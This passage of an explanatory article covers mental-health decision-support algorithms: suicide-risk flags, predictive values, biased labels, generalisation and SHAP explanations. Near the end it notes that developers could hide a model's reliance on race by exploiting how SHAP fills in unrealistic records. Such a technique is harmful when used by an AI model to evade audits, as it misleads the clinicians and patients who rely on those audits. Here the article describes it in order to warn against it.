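# Explainability, bias mitigation and contestability in clinical decision-support algorithms for mental health care

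## Decision-support algorithms in mental health care and what is asked of them

A clinical decision-support algorithm is software that turns patient data into a score, a flag or a recommendation for a clinician, who then makes the decision. In mental health care, the best-known examples estimate the risk of suicide from a patient's medical record. Others sort new referrals, predict violence on psychiatric wards or rank antidepressants by how likely a patient is to respond. Chatbots that offer therapy directly to the public are a different kind of product, because no clinician reviews the output before it reaches the patient.

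A score of this kind can change who calls a patient, how soon someone assesses them and how closely staff watch them. The patient may never learn it exists. Regulators, professional bodies and ethicists commonly ask that such tools be explainable, transparent, fair and contestable. What each requirement can achieve depends on how the tools work and how often they are wrong.

### From health record to clinician's decision

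*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes how neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tried out a decision-support algorithm for six months from August 2022. Not all of the clinics ask every patient about suicide, although some of the diseases they treat, such as Huntington disease, raise the risk.

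When a patient checks in, the software reads the diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details already in the electronic record. A statistical model, meaning a formula whose weights the developers fitted to the records of earlier patients, converts these into a probability that the patient will attempt suicide within 30 days. The software flags the visit if that probability is at least 2%, a threshold the developers set after earlier tests. Over the six months, it flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%).

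Walsh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of two ways to show clinicians that a model had flagged a patient for suicide risk. In about half of the flagged visits, a window popped up and interrupted the clinician's work. In the rest, only the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient's summary panel. Either way, the clinician could go through a standard suicide-risk questionnaire with the patient, assess the risk in some other way, or do nothing. Clinicians chose to assess in 42% of the pop-up visits and in 4% of the others. Both groups had the same model and threshold, so the difference came from the display. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt in the following 30 days, so the trial could not measure whether responding to a flag prevents suicide.

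A threshold can also be a fixed share of patients. Every month, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a model named REACH VET on some six million patients and flags the top 0.1%, roughly 6,300 people, whatever their absolute risk. A coordinator at each VA medical centre receives the list, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). Staff review each case and decide whether to contact the veteran, who can decline what they offer. A fixed share keeps the monthly workload steady, but a patient who ranks just below the cutoff is not flagged, however high their risk.

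### Measuring how well a score performs

Suppose a service holds records on 100,000 patients, and 100 of them will attempt suicide during a given period, a *base rate* of 0.1%. A tool's *sensitivity*, or true positive rate, is the share of people who have the outcome whom it flags. If it flags 50 of the 100, its sensitivity is 50%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who do not have the outcome whom the tool flags anyway. If that rate is 5%, which researchers often state as a specificity of 95%, the tool also flags 4,995 of the remaining 99,900 patients. Of its 5,045 flags, 50 are correct, so its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, is about 1%.

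The same sum has a shorter form:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

Here the ratio is 50% ÷ 5% = 10, so a flag moves the odds from 1 to 999 up to 10 to 999. That is real information about the patient, but ten times a tiny number is still small. Nor is the invented tool unusually bad. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9, with sensitivity of 45% to 82% and specificity of 91% to 95%. They also gathered base rates for several populations. With those rates, the tool in the example would perform like this:

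| Outcome over one year | Base rate | True flags per 100,000 | False flags per 100,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| The worked example | 0.1% | 50 | 4,995 | 1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric ward | 0.5% | 250 | 4,975 | 5% |
| Suicide after discharge for self-harm | 2% | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| Further self-harm after discharge for self-harm | 16% | 8,000 | 4,200 | 66% |

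A high base rate also inflates some of the positive predictive values reported in research. Developers often test a model on a sample in which half the people had the outcome. On such a sample, the tool above, unchanged, would have a positive predictive value of 91%. One study reviewed by Spittal and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 90% in a sample of 600 American children. In that sample, 47% had harmed themselves, a higher proportion than among patients in any emergency department.

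*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) tested the model at a real base rate, using records from five months of 2018. On average, 3.4 of the 6,276 people flagged each month died by suicide in the next 30 days, a positive predictive value of 0.054%. The unflagged group accounted for 98.1% of the suicides. Even a perfect model's positive predictive value could not have exceeded about 2.8%, because some 6,300 people were flagged each month and only about 180 VA patients died by suicide in a month. Counting attempts as well as deaths raised REACH VET's positive predictive value to 5.2%.

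Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough. Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient who comes in after self-harm. But a positive predictive value means little unless we know what staff do when a patient is flagged, since a needless admission is much worse than a needless telephone call. Harris and colleagues, who criticise the model, still point to an earlier evaluation that linked the REACH VET programme to about 5% fewer documented suicide attempts, though not to fewer deaths.

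Unlike the measures so far, *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate either, so when the outcome is rare, a tool can have an AUC of 0.9 and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

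*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 people scored at 10% will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still get the percentages wrong, as may have happened in the Vanderbilt trial. The 561 flagged patients had an average predicted risk of just over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days, but the records showed none. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, and screening may have averted others, but the gap is wide enough to suspect that the predicted risks were too high for neurology patients. Poor calibration matters much less when a coordinator works down a ranked list than when a clinician quotes a percentage to a patient.

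### Kinds of tool and their use in 2026

Suicide-risk flags are the most established kind of decision-support algorithm in mental health care. REACH VET has run nationally since 2017 and, by the VA's count, has identified more than 130,000 veterans. Version 2.0, released in 2025, drops race and ethnicity as inputs and adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). An Oak Ridge National Laboratory summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, gives the number of predictors as 650 and describes performance as equitable across demographic groups. The accuracy figures from Harris and colleagues apply to the older model, which had 61 predictors. The Mayo Clinic and Kaiser Permanente have also turned to machine learning for this purpose, according to *Enhancing personalized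 suicide risk prediction for VA patients*.

Good trials of this use are only now appearing. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a trial testing whether a risk model reduces suicide attempts in three large health systems. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert still in development in Barcelona.

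Opioid-risk scores similarly estimate the risk of overdose. Government Executive (2025) reports that the VA uses an AI model to estimate a veteran's risk of a suicide- or overdose-related health event, or death, in the next year.

Psychiatric wards still routinely predict aggression with checklists that staff fill in by hand, such as the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), whose seven items include irritability and verbal threats. Machine-learning versions are still at the research stage. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, a model built from the records of 4,651 patients at a hospital in Ontario. PRIME predicts whether staff will log an adverse event in the next 24 hours, and it reached an AUC of 0.81, against 0.61 for DASA. The comparison is slightly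 unfair to DASA, which covers only aggression, because the logged events included self-harm. PRIME predicted only about 30% of the events.

Prediction of psychosis, relapse and recovery is also largely a research activity. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Nursing Practice*, a 2025 review, lists studies on depression, psychosis, eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Such models often generalise poorly. In *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry*, Chen, Schultebraucks and Wu (2026) describe models of treatment outcomes in schizophrenia whose accuracy fell to chance when researchers applied them to clinical trials outside the training data.

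*Blocking the Reflection*, a paper on "digital twins" in psychiatry, reports an AUC of 0.65 for a recent model that chooses among ten antidepressants. Its developers trained and tested the model on data from 9,042 patients, and no clinic was using it as of January 2026. Yet three commercial products that recommend antidepressants already carry the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe.

Algorithms are in everyday use for triaging referrals. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) has adopted Limbic Access, which uses a chatbot to question people who refer themselves for therapy. It sends the clinician a report with likely diagnoses, flags people who may be at risk so that they get priority assessment, and redirects those the service cannot treat.

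Language models that summarise notes or suggest diagnoses have the shortest regulatory record. According to *Blocking the Reflection*, no medical device for mental health contained one in January 2026, and the European Union had certified only one such system for decision support in any branch of medicine. The VA has been developing software that searches clinicians' notes for patients who have both an opioid use disorder and access to a gun. A clinician would then read the notes that triggered each alert.

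### The evidence behind marketed products

Regulatory clearance does not guarantee that a product has published external validation, meaning a test on data that the developers had not used to build the model. *AI-enabled clinical decision support tools for mental healthcare* (Kleine, Kokje and colleagues, 2025) started with 240 product names and found websites for 84. Only seven were AI tools that support clinical decisions about mental disorders and had clearance from a US, EU or UK regulator. The review found published external validation for two of the seven, in five papers. None of the papers reported a randomised trial or any harms, and on average they included 52% of the items on a standard reporting checklist.

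The results in those papers were mixed. An autism diagnosis aid reached a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 79% in 425 children, but these figures exclude children for whom the software gave no definite answer. Ada, an app that suggests diagnoses from a patient's answers, performed much worse in 49 patients at a psychotherapy clinic. It detected 65% to 71% of mood disorders but fewer than 30% of somatoform disorders, in which distress appears as bodily symptoms. Kleine and colleagues found no qualifying paper on Limbic Access, though they had excluded studies of its triage function. They could not find out the risk class of the three antidepressant products or how these products combined genetic with clinical data, and the vendors did not answer their emails.

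The situation in the United States is similar. Albitar and colleagues (2026) counted 16 digital mental health products authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Four of them support diagnosis, all for autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The quality of the evidence varied so much that the researchers advise clinicians not to treat authorisation as proof of effectiveness. Studies of tools in actual use are even scarcer. In *The Use of AI in Mental Health Services to Support Decision-Making*, Auf, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) screened 1,217 articles for systems mature enough to try in a realistic care setting and included 12.

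### The four demands

*Explainability* is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why a model produced a particular score for a particular patient. *Transparency* is disclosure about the tool as a whole: its purpose, training data, validation, performance and limits. *Fairness* concerns whether errors or benefits differ between groups of patients. A fairness audit tests for such differences, and bias mitigation is any change to the data, training, threshold or use of the model meant to reduce them. *Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge an algorithmic inference and have someone reconsider or correct it.

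People often treat explainability, transparency, fairness and contestability as a single property called trustworthy AI, but a tool can satisfy one and fail the rest. For example, ward software might list, beside each patient's aggression score, the three entries in the record that raised it most. That makes the score explainable, at least in outline. But if the manufacturer publishes nothing about the tool's training data or error rates, the tool is not transparent, and if it raises false alarms about Black patients twice as often as about white patients, it is not fair. A patient might also learn that the top entry describes a fight that someone else started. If nobody at the hospital is responsible for correcting the entry and rerunning the score, the patient has no effective way to contest it.

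PRIME is a real example of the split between explanation and fairness. Its developers identified which inputs drove the predictions and found that the model caught 16% of events among Black patients and 38% among white patients, though the test data included only 73 Black patients. Publishing these results was transparent but did not reduce the gap.

Researchers check for such gaps less often than the subject's prominence would suggest. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from 2013 to 2024. Seven included a fairness or bias audit, and six dealt with legal compliance. Outside research, a November 2026 briefing from the Centre for Mental Health, *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, describes concern about transparency, security and bias, and regulation that lags behind the technology.

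### What sets psychiatry apart

These demands apply in every branch of medicine that uses algorithms, but they are harder to meet in psychiatry. A cardiologist who doubts a risk score can order a blood test, while a psychiatrist usually has no comparable test. Chen and colleagues cite an attempt to identify depression from brain scans of 1,801 people, in which the classifier was about 62% accurate.

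The outcomes that models predict are also less objective than they look. An "aggressive incident" enters the data because a member of staff judged that something was aggressive and wrote it down, so the model's *label*, the recorded outcome it is trained to predict, depends partly on that person's judgement.

Most countries allow doctors to detain and treat some psychiatric patients against their will, so an algorithm's score may influence a decision that the patient cannot refuse. Patients are also the people most likely to know that their record is wrong, but staff may mistake their objection for a symptom.

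## How clinical judgement and unequal care enter the data

A model trained on health records learns to predict what staff write down. If staff misread one group of patients more often than another, or see that group less often, the model's scores will reproduce the difference, and nothing in the records will identify it as an error.

### Diagnoses and incidents as labels

Clinicians diagnose schizophrenia from what the patient says and does. In the United States, Black people are about 2.4 times as likely as white people to receive the diagnosis, according to a meta-analysis by Olbert and colleagues summarised in *The weaponization of medicine*. The gap was not significantly narrower in the fourteen studies that used validated checklists or structured interviews, in which the clinician works through set questions. This suggests that loose clinical impressions may not be the whole cause, although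 the analysis could have missed a small effect.

The same pattern appears in ordinary practice. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* covers 1,155 visits to American doctors' offices between 2010 and 2015 by people with schizophrenia or a related psychosis. Black people make up roughly 13% of the population but accounted for 24% of the schizophrenia visits and 26% of those for unspecified psychosis.

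Poverty and discrimination may make psychosis itself more common, so a higher rate of diagnosis does not prove misdiagnosis. But *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* raises the possibility that clinicians under-diagnose bipolar disorder in Black patients and attribute its symptoms to schizophrenia or major depression. Population surveys find few differences in bipolar disorder between racial groups, though they include too few cases to be conclusive. A diagnostic model trained on clinical records will reproduce both real differences in illness and diagnostic errors, and its developer cannot tell from the records how much each contributes to the gap.

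Aggression is at least as open to interpretation. Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, trained models on clinical notes from two Dutch psychiatric hospitals. An admission counted as violent if staff filed at least one incident form between the second day and the end of the fourth week. Verbal threats counted the same as physical attacks, regardless of severity. Both hospitals required staff to report every incident, but staff still had to judge whether a raised voice was a threat.

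The effect on a model is easy to work out. If staff never log an event that did not happen, then:

recorded risk = true risk × share of events that staff record

Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups threaten someone, but staff log 80% of the threats in the first group and only 40% in the second. A model that fits the logs perfectly will score the first group at 8% and the second at 4%, although both groups make threats at the same rate. The model will also look well calibrated when its developers test it, because the test records come from the same staff, and it could pass a fairness audit that relies on those records. Exposing the problem would require a separate record of threats, such as one kept by independent observers on the ward.

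### Missed suicides and attempts

Even when the outcome is death rather than aggression, someone has to decide whether it was suicide. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, built two models that missed far more suicides among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients than among white patients. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) gives one possible reason, which is that suicides in these groups may be recorded as accidents. If a coroner rules a suicide by overdose accidental, the training data will show that the patient did not die by suicide, and the model will learn to rate similar patients as lower risk. The researchers did not test this explanation.

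Attempts are harder to count. If a patient takes an overdose at home and tells nobody, it does not appear in the records, and staff do not record every attempt they know about. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues followed a team at GGzE, a Dutch mental health institution, as it built a model from the records of 5,044 patients (*Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, 2026). GGzE had two registers of suicide incidents, and their totals differed because the medical director's office kept only the severe cases. The team used the longer register, but clinicians thought even its numbers were too low.

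Some incidents were probably missing because they were hard to classify, not only because staff were careless. GGzE asks staff to separate suicide attempts from self-harm meant to relieve emotional pain, and in milder cases the patient's intention may be unclear. The team tried to find the missing incidents by running text-analysis software over the daily notes. The software found many mentions of suicide but could not identify actual incidents, partly because staff write phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" and use templates that contain a question about suicide. Reading a small sample by hand took three days, which was too slow for a permanent solution.

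Missing events do limited harm if staff miss the same share everywhere. By the formula above, every score is then too low, but the ranking of patients does not change. When recording is uneven, the ranking is also wrong, and a service that works down the list will call the wrong people.

### Thin records

The inputs also have gaps. A person with severe depression who has never seen a psychiatrist has no diagnosis, prescriptions or earlier suicide attempts on file, so their record looks much like that of a person who is well. Kaiser Permanente lists barriers to care and under-diagnosis among the other possible reasons for its models' failures, and Chen and colleagues warn of similar gaps in poorer patients' records.

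*Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk* (Levis, Dimambro and colleagues, 2024) examined the REACH VET scores of 4,810 VA patients in the month before they died by suicide. About 46% had ranked below roughly the top quarter of patients by predicted risk, and this group had more missing data than those who ranked higher. The proportion was 49% among white patients, 63% among Native American and Pacific Islander patients and 64% among Black patients. Missing data may not fully explain these results, because older and married patients also tended to score low, and any model that ranks people by risk will place members of lower-risk groups further down, even if their records are complete.

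Clinicians at GGzE thought the best predictors would be the answers to a suicide questionnaire that staff are supposed to complete for every patient at least once a year, but the team found a recent one in only 22% of cases. Clinicians suspected that their colleagues often filled it in only when they were already worried about a patient. If so, a model that used the answers would partly be predicting clinicians' worry. Patients under 18 were also less likely to have a completed questionnaire, despite comparable incident rates. The team therefore had to build its predictors from other data. It also dropped ethnicity because staff so often left the entry blank, and those blanks will make it hard to check whether the finished model errs more often for some ethnic groups.

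Some of the proxy measures were crude. For example, the team measured the quality of the therapeutic relationship by the number of main practitioners a patient had during a hospital stay, knowing that this number might not reflect that quality.

### Police admission, housing and race

Even an accurate input may describe how other people treated the patient. In the hospitals that Menger and colleagues studied, the words in early notes associated with later violence included "aggressive" and "angry", but also "emergency medication", "seclusion room" and the Dutch abbreviation for emergency detention. The phrase "status voluntary" was associated with less violence. These entries contain some information about the patient, since the authorities seldom detain people without a reason, but they also depend on who calls the police and whom the police decide to pick up.

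Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) studied 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto between 2016 and 2022. Nurses used the DASA checklist to rate each patient's risk of violence over the next 24 hours, and the researchers compared these ratings with the incidents that staff logged. They focused mainly on patients whom nurses rated as high-risk but who did not become violent, since bias might explain some of those ratings.

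According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), risk ratings matched outcomes in 76% of cases, most often because a nurse gave a low rating and no incident followed. Agreement was much lower for Black patients, patients brought in by police, and patients in supported or unstable housing.

When the researchers looked at one characteristic at a time, Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were more likely than white patients to receive a high rating and then not be violent, as were men compared with women. They then adjusted for all the characteristics at once, which amounts to comparing patients of different races who have the same housing, diagnosis and route of admission. After this adjustment, the associations with race and gender weakened or lost statistical significance.

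Other associations remained. Patients who arrived with the police were 2.14 times as likely to receive an apparently false high rating as those who admitted themselves (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). People in supportive or unstable housing were more likely to receive such a rating than home owners. Patients with bipolar, neurodevelopmental or neurocognitive disorders were about three times as likely to receive one as patients with depression or anxiety.

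Race may still affect ratings even if adjusting for route of admission removes the difference between Black and white patients. Suppose that nurses ignore race entirely, but wrongly give a high rating to 40% of patients who come with the police and 20% of those who come alone. If the police bring in half of the Black patients and a fifth of the white patients, 30% of Black patients and 24% of white patients receive a false high rating, a risk ratio of 1.25. Adjusting for route of admission reduces that ratio to 1, yet Black patients still receive false high ratings more often. If the police bring in more Black patients because of their race, the adjustment has removed part of the effect of race rather than a distortion of it.

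The weaker associations suggest that nurses mostly rated patients of different races alike when their circumstances were the same. This is not certain, because one of those circumstances is diagnosis, which race may already have influenced. Hospital records also can't show why more patients from one group arrive with the police. Officers may be quicker to intervene when a Black person is in distress, or poor access to care may mean that more Black patients reach hospital only in a crisis. Dharma and colleagues conclude that severe mental illness and systemic factors such as police admission and housing were the main drivers of the racial gaps, but race could have acted through all of them.

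Some of the apparently false ratings may also have been correct. Nurses assess risk to prevent violence, and if they calmed or medicated a patient in time, a correct rating would look like a false alarm in this analysis.

Deleting race from a model's inputs still leaves police admission and housing in place, which is a practical difficulty for anyone building one. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* warns that racial profiling in police admissions can become embedded in training data. The model it describes, which used records from the same Toronto hospital, raised more false alarms for Black and Middle Eastern patients and for people admitted by the police.

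### How the tool changes later records

Once a tool is in use, it influences the data its developers will use to retrain it. Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, in *Doubt or punish*, studied a pilot of a violence-prediction algorithm in two Dutch acute clinics, where staff may isolate or sedate patients to control violence. If such an algorithm flags a man, staff sedate him and he hurts nobody, his record will show a high-risk patient with no incident. After enough cases like his, a retrained model would give similar patients low scores, and staff would lose a warning that had worked.

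Errors can also reinforce themselves. Staff who watch a flagged patient closely will log minor incidents that they would miss in other patients, which makes the flag look right.

GGzE came close to building in another loop of this kind. To save time, someone proposed letting the algorithm choose which patients completed the suicide questionnaire. Patients with low scores would not have been asked to complete it, so any suicidal thoughts they had would have been less likely to reach the record, and the next round of training would have confirmed their low scores. The medical director and other clinical experts rejected the idea because they thought an unfinished algorithm should not replace an established tool. They proposed instead that software should monitor the tone of the daily notes and prompt staff to complete a questionnaire if the tone worsened and the patient had no recent one. These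 prompts can only add assessments, but the algorithm is not yet in clinical use, so its effect on the records has not been observed.

### Performance in new settings

A model that has partly learned one hospital's recording habits should perform worse at another hospital. Menger and colleagues tested two hospitals' violence prediction models at each other's sites. At the first hospital, the AUC fell from 0.80 with its own model to 0.72 with the other's. At the second, it fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and sensitivity dropped from 34% to 13%. Recording habits may explain some of this, but so may differences between the patients, who were on average 12 years older at the second hospital and more often had addictions.

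In *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reviewed 308 models published up to September 2020 and found that only 20% had been validated on independent data. Of the 49 models with an AUC for both the original and the new sample, 38 had a lower AUC on the new one. The reviewers rated 94.5% of the models at high risk of bias. Bias here means flaws in design or analysis that can make a model look more accurate than it is, not unfairness between groups. The most common flaw was too little data. The median model had about four outcome events for each predictor its developers considered, while the customary minimum is ten.

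Different recording habits cannot explain every failure. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) describes the schizophrenia models that Chen and colleagues cite as a warning. The models used data from five drug trials with 1,513 patients, and all five trials measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.72 on the patients used to build them and 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial. On other trials they averaged 0.54, and only 3 of the 20 pairings of training and test trials beat chance. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

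Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients differed too much between trials, that the trials had not collected the right information, such as data on social circumstances, or that outcomes depend too heavily on context. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, offer a simpler explanation, which is that the earlier models used up to 217 predictors and most may have been noise. With 33 predictors, one type of model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.61, which fell to 0.53 when the researchers added 104 columns of random numbers. A combination of five models, trained on 4,384 patients with the 33 predictors, reached 0.68 on three trials not used in training.

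That suggests the failure is at least partly a problem of method rather than something inherent to psychiatry. Another recent paper, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, supports this view. It reports models of remission that reached a balanced accuracy of 64% to 66% when researchers exchanged them between patients with established schizophrenia and patients in a first episode of psychosis. These results are better than chance, but even at 66% the average error rate is about one in three.

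The model that has transferred best to new samples so far had an easier task. It estimates how depressed someone is now, which a clinician can simply ask, rather than predicting what will happen next. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, trained it on 366 inpatients in Münster, using five variables that included neuroticism and emotional abuse in childhood. In nine other samples, its estimates correlated with actual severity at 0.48 to 0.73. The severity scores used to train it also came from questionnaires that patients filled in themselves, so they did not depend on what staff noticed or chose to record.

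A hospital can test a model on its own past patients before relying on it, which would reveal a drop in accuracy like the one between the two Dutch hospitals. But if the hospital's staff share a bias with the staff who produced the training data, the test would not reveal it, because the local records would contain the same mistakes.

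## How a risk score is explained

A clinician who can see that a score rests largely on a police admission may question the score, even if it agrees perfectly with the hospital's records. Some models are short enough for the clinician to read in full. For the rest, developers use a separate method to explain a prediction after the model has made it, which is called a *post hoc explanation*.

### Scores simple enough to read

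Suppose a service estimates the risk of a suicide attempt from three features: whether the patient has attempted suicide before, whether the police brought them in, and their age. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to give the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*:

log-odds = constant + 1.2 × prior attempt + 0.7 × police admission − 0.02 × age

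The first two features are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a prior attempt multiplies them by about 3.3, a police admission multiplies them by about 2, and each extra year of age lowers them by about 2%. Anyone who has the formula can work out the score by hand and see what it leaves out, such as how the patient feels today.

A points score simplifies this further by using small whole numbers as weights. Rounding the original weights is the easiest way to make one, but here that gives 1, 1 and 0, so a police admission would count as much as an earlier suicide attempt and age would not count at all. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) warns that rounding can damage calibration in ways that are difficult to fix, and presents an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that searches directly for the whole-number weights that fit the data best.

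The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of such models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the general problem of building a short, accurate model as a search for the one with the lowest value of:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

If the developer sets λ at 0.01, an extra term is included only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. RiskSLIM replaces the error rate with logistic loss, which penalises predicted probabilities that are far from the actual outcome.

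RiskSLIM produced the current version of the World Health Organization's screening scale for adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), according to *Evaluation of the German Version of the Adult Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Self-Report Screening*. The scale has six questions, such as how often a person leaves their seat in meetings. Psychiatric News (2017) reported that two of the six do not directly match the official diagnostic symptoms, and anyone reading the scale can notice and question this mismatch.

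Services still need to test a readable score in each setting where they want to use it. Ustun, Adler and colleagues (2017) found that the ADHD scale had a specificity of 96% in the general population but 74% at a specialist clinic. Its positive predictive value was still higher at the clinic, at 83% compared with 67%, because more than half of the clinic's patients had ADHD.

Rudin argues that simple models are seldom much less accurate than complex ones when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or diagnosis. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes in more than 130 factors, but in data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates.

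PRIME predicts ward incidents much better than the DASA checklist, but this is weak evidence against Rudin's argument because the two draw on different information. A fairer test would compare PRIME with a sparse model, one with few terms, fitted to the same inputs. Rudin's argument is weaker for free text and recordings, where a single word or sound means little by itself. Building a good sparse model also takes more computation and clinical expertise than training a complex one.

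### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that can explain a prediction from any model. It takes the model, one patient's record and a sample of other patients' records. It returns a positive or negative number for each feature, and these numbers add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score.

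The arithmetic comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the score one would expect from the model knowing only the features in the set S. Reveal the patient's features one at a time and note how much v changes when feature *i* appears. The change can depend on which features are already known, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. That average is the feature's *Shapley value*, φᵢ:

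φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature *i*. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given value function v, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature whose effect grows when developers revise the model must not get less credit than before.

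In a linear model with independent features, the sum reduces to a feature's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. One example is a 30-year-old who has attempted suicide before and arrived with the police. The patient is at a service where the average age is 45, 5% of patients have a prior attempt, and the police bring in 30%.

| Feature | Coefficient × departure from average | Contribution to log-odds |
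|---|---|---|
| Prior attempt | 1.2 × (1 − 0.05) | 1.14 |
| Police admission | 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) | 0.49 |
| Age | −0.02 × (30 − 45) | 0.30 |
| Sum | | 1.93 |

A sum of 1.93 in log-odds means this patient's odds are about 6.9 times the odds at the average feature values. If the model gives a risk of 1% at those values, it gives this patient a risk of about 6.5%.

The table shows what raised or lowered the score only relative to a particular group. If that group were a ward where the police bring in 80% of patients, the same admission would contribute 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.14, even though the model and the patient's score would be the same.

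A contribution also does not identify a cause. Arriving with the police might make a person more desperate, or the police might be called to people who are already desperate, and the model would give the same 0.49 in both cases. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, makes the general point that a contribution to a model's output does not by itself reveal a causal mechanism or a treatment that would work. The contribution also does not settle whether police admission ought to count towards the score, because the 0.49 would be calculated correctly even if officers detained Black people in distress more readily than white people.

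### Correlated features and approximations

Real features are rarely independent. Suppose a model uses only police admission, with the same weight of 0.7, and ignores race. Half of the patients are Black and half are white, and the police bring in 50% of the Black patients and 10% of the white patients, or 30% overall. Because race and police admission are related, SHAP can give two different answers for how much race contributed to the score of a Black patient brought in by the police.

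If the software treats the features as independent, race contributes nothing and police admission contributes 0.49. But Lundberg and Lee define v as the expected score given what is known, and knowing that a patient is Black raises the expected score by 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.14. Race therefore contributes 0.14 when it comes first in the order and nothing when police admission comes first, which averages to 0.07 and leaves 0.42 for police admission. Both calculations follow the Shapley formula, but race is listed as a reason only in the second.

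Rudin describes a similar confusion over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation cannot replace an audit, because a model that does not use race can still flag one racial group far more often than another.

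Developers usually approximate Shapley values because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. The 61 predictors in the original REACH VET model form more than two quintillion sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning no efficient solution is known, and that the standard approximations assume independent features and a linear model.

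Filling in unknown features independently also creates records that no patient could have, such as a discharge after self-harm with no history of self-harm. A developer could hide a model's reliance on race by making it behave differently on such records. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that SHAP is open to attack and repeat the advice to keep unrealistic records out of the calculation.

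### LIME

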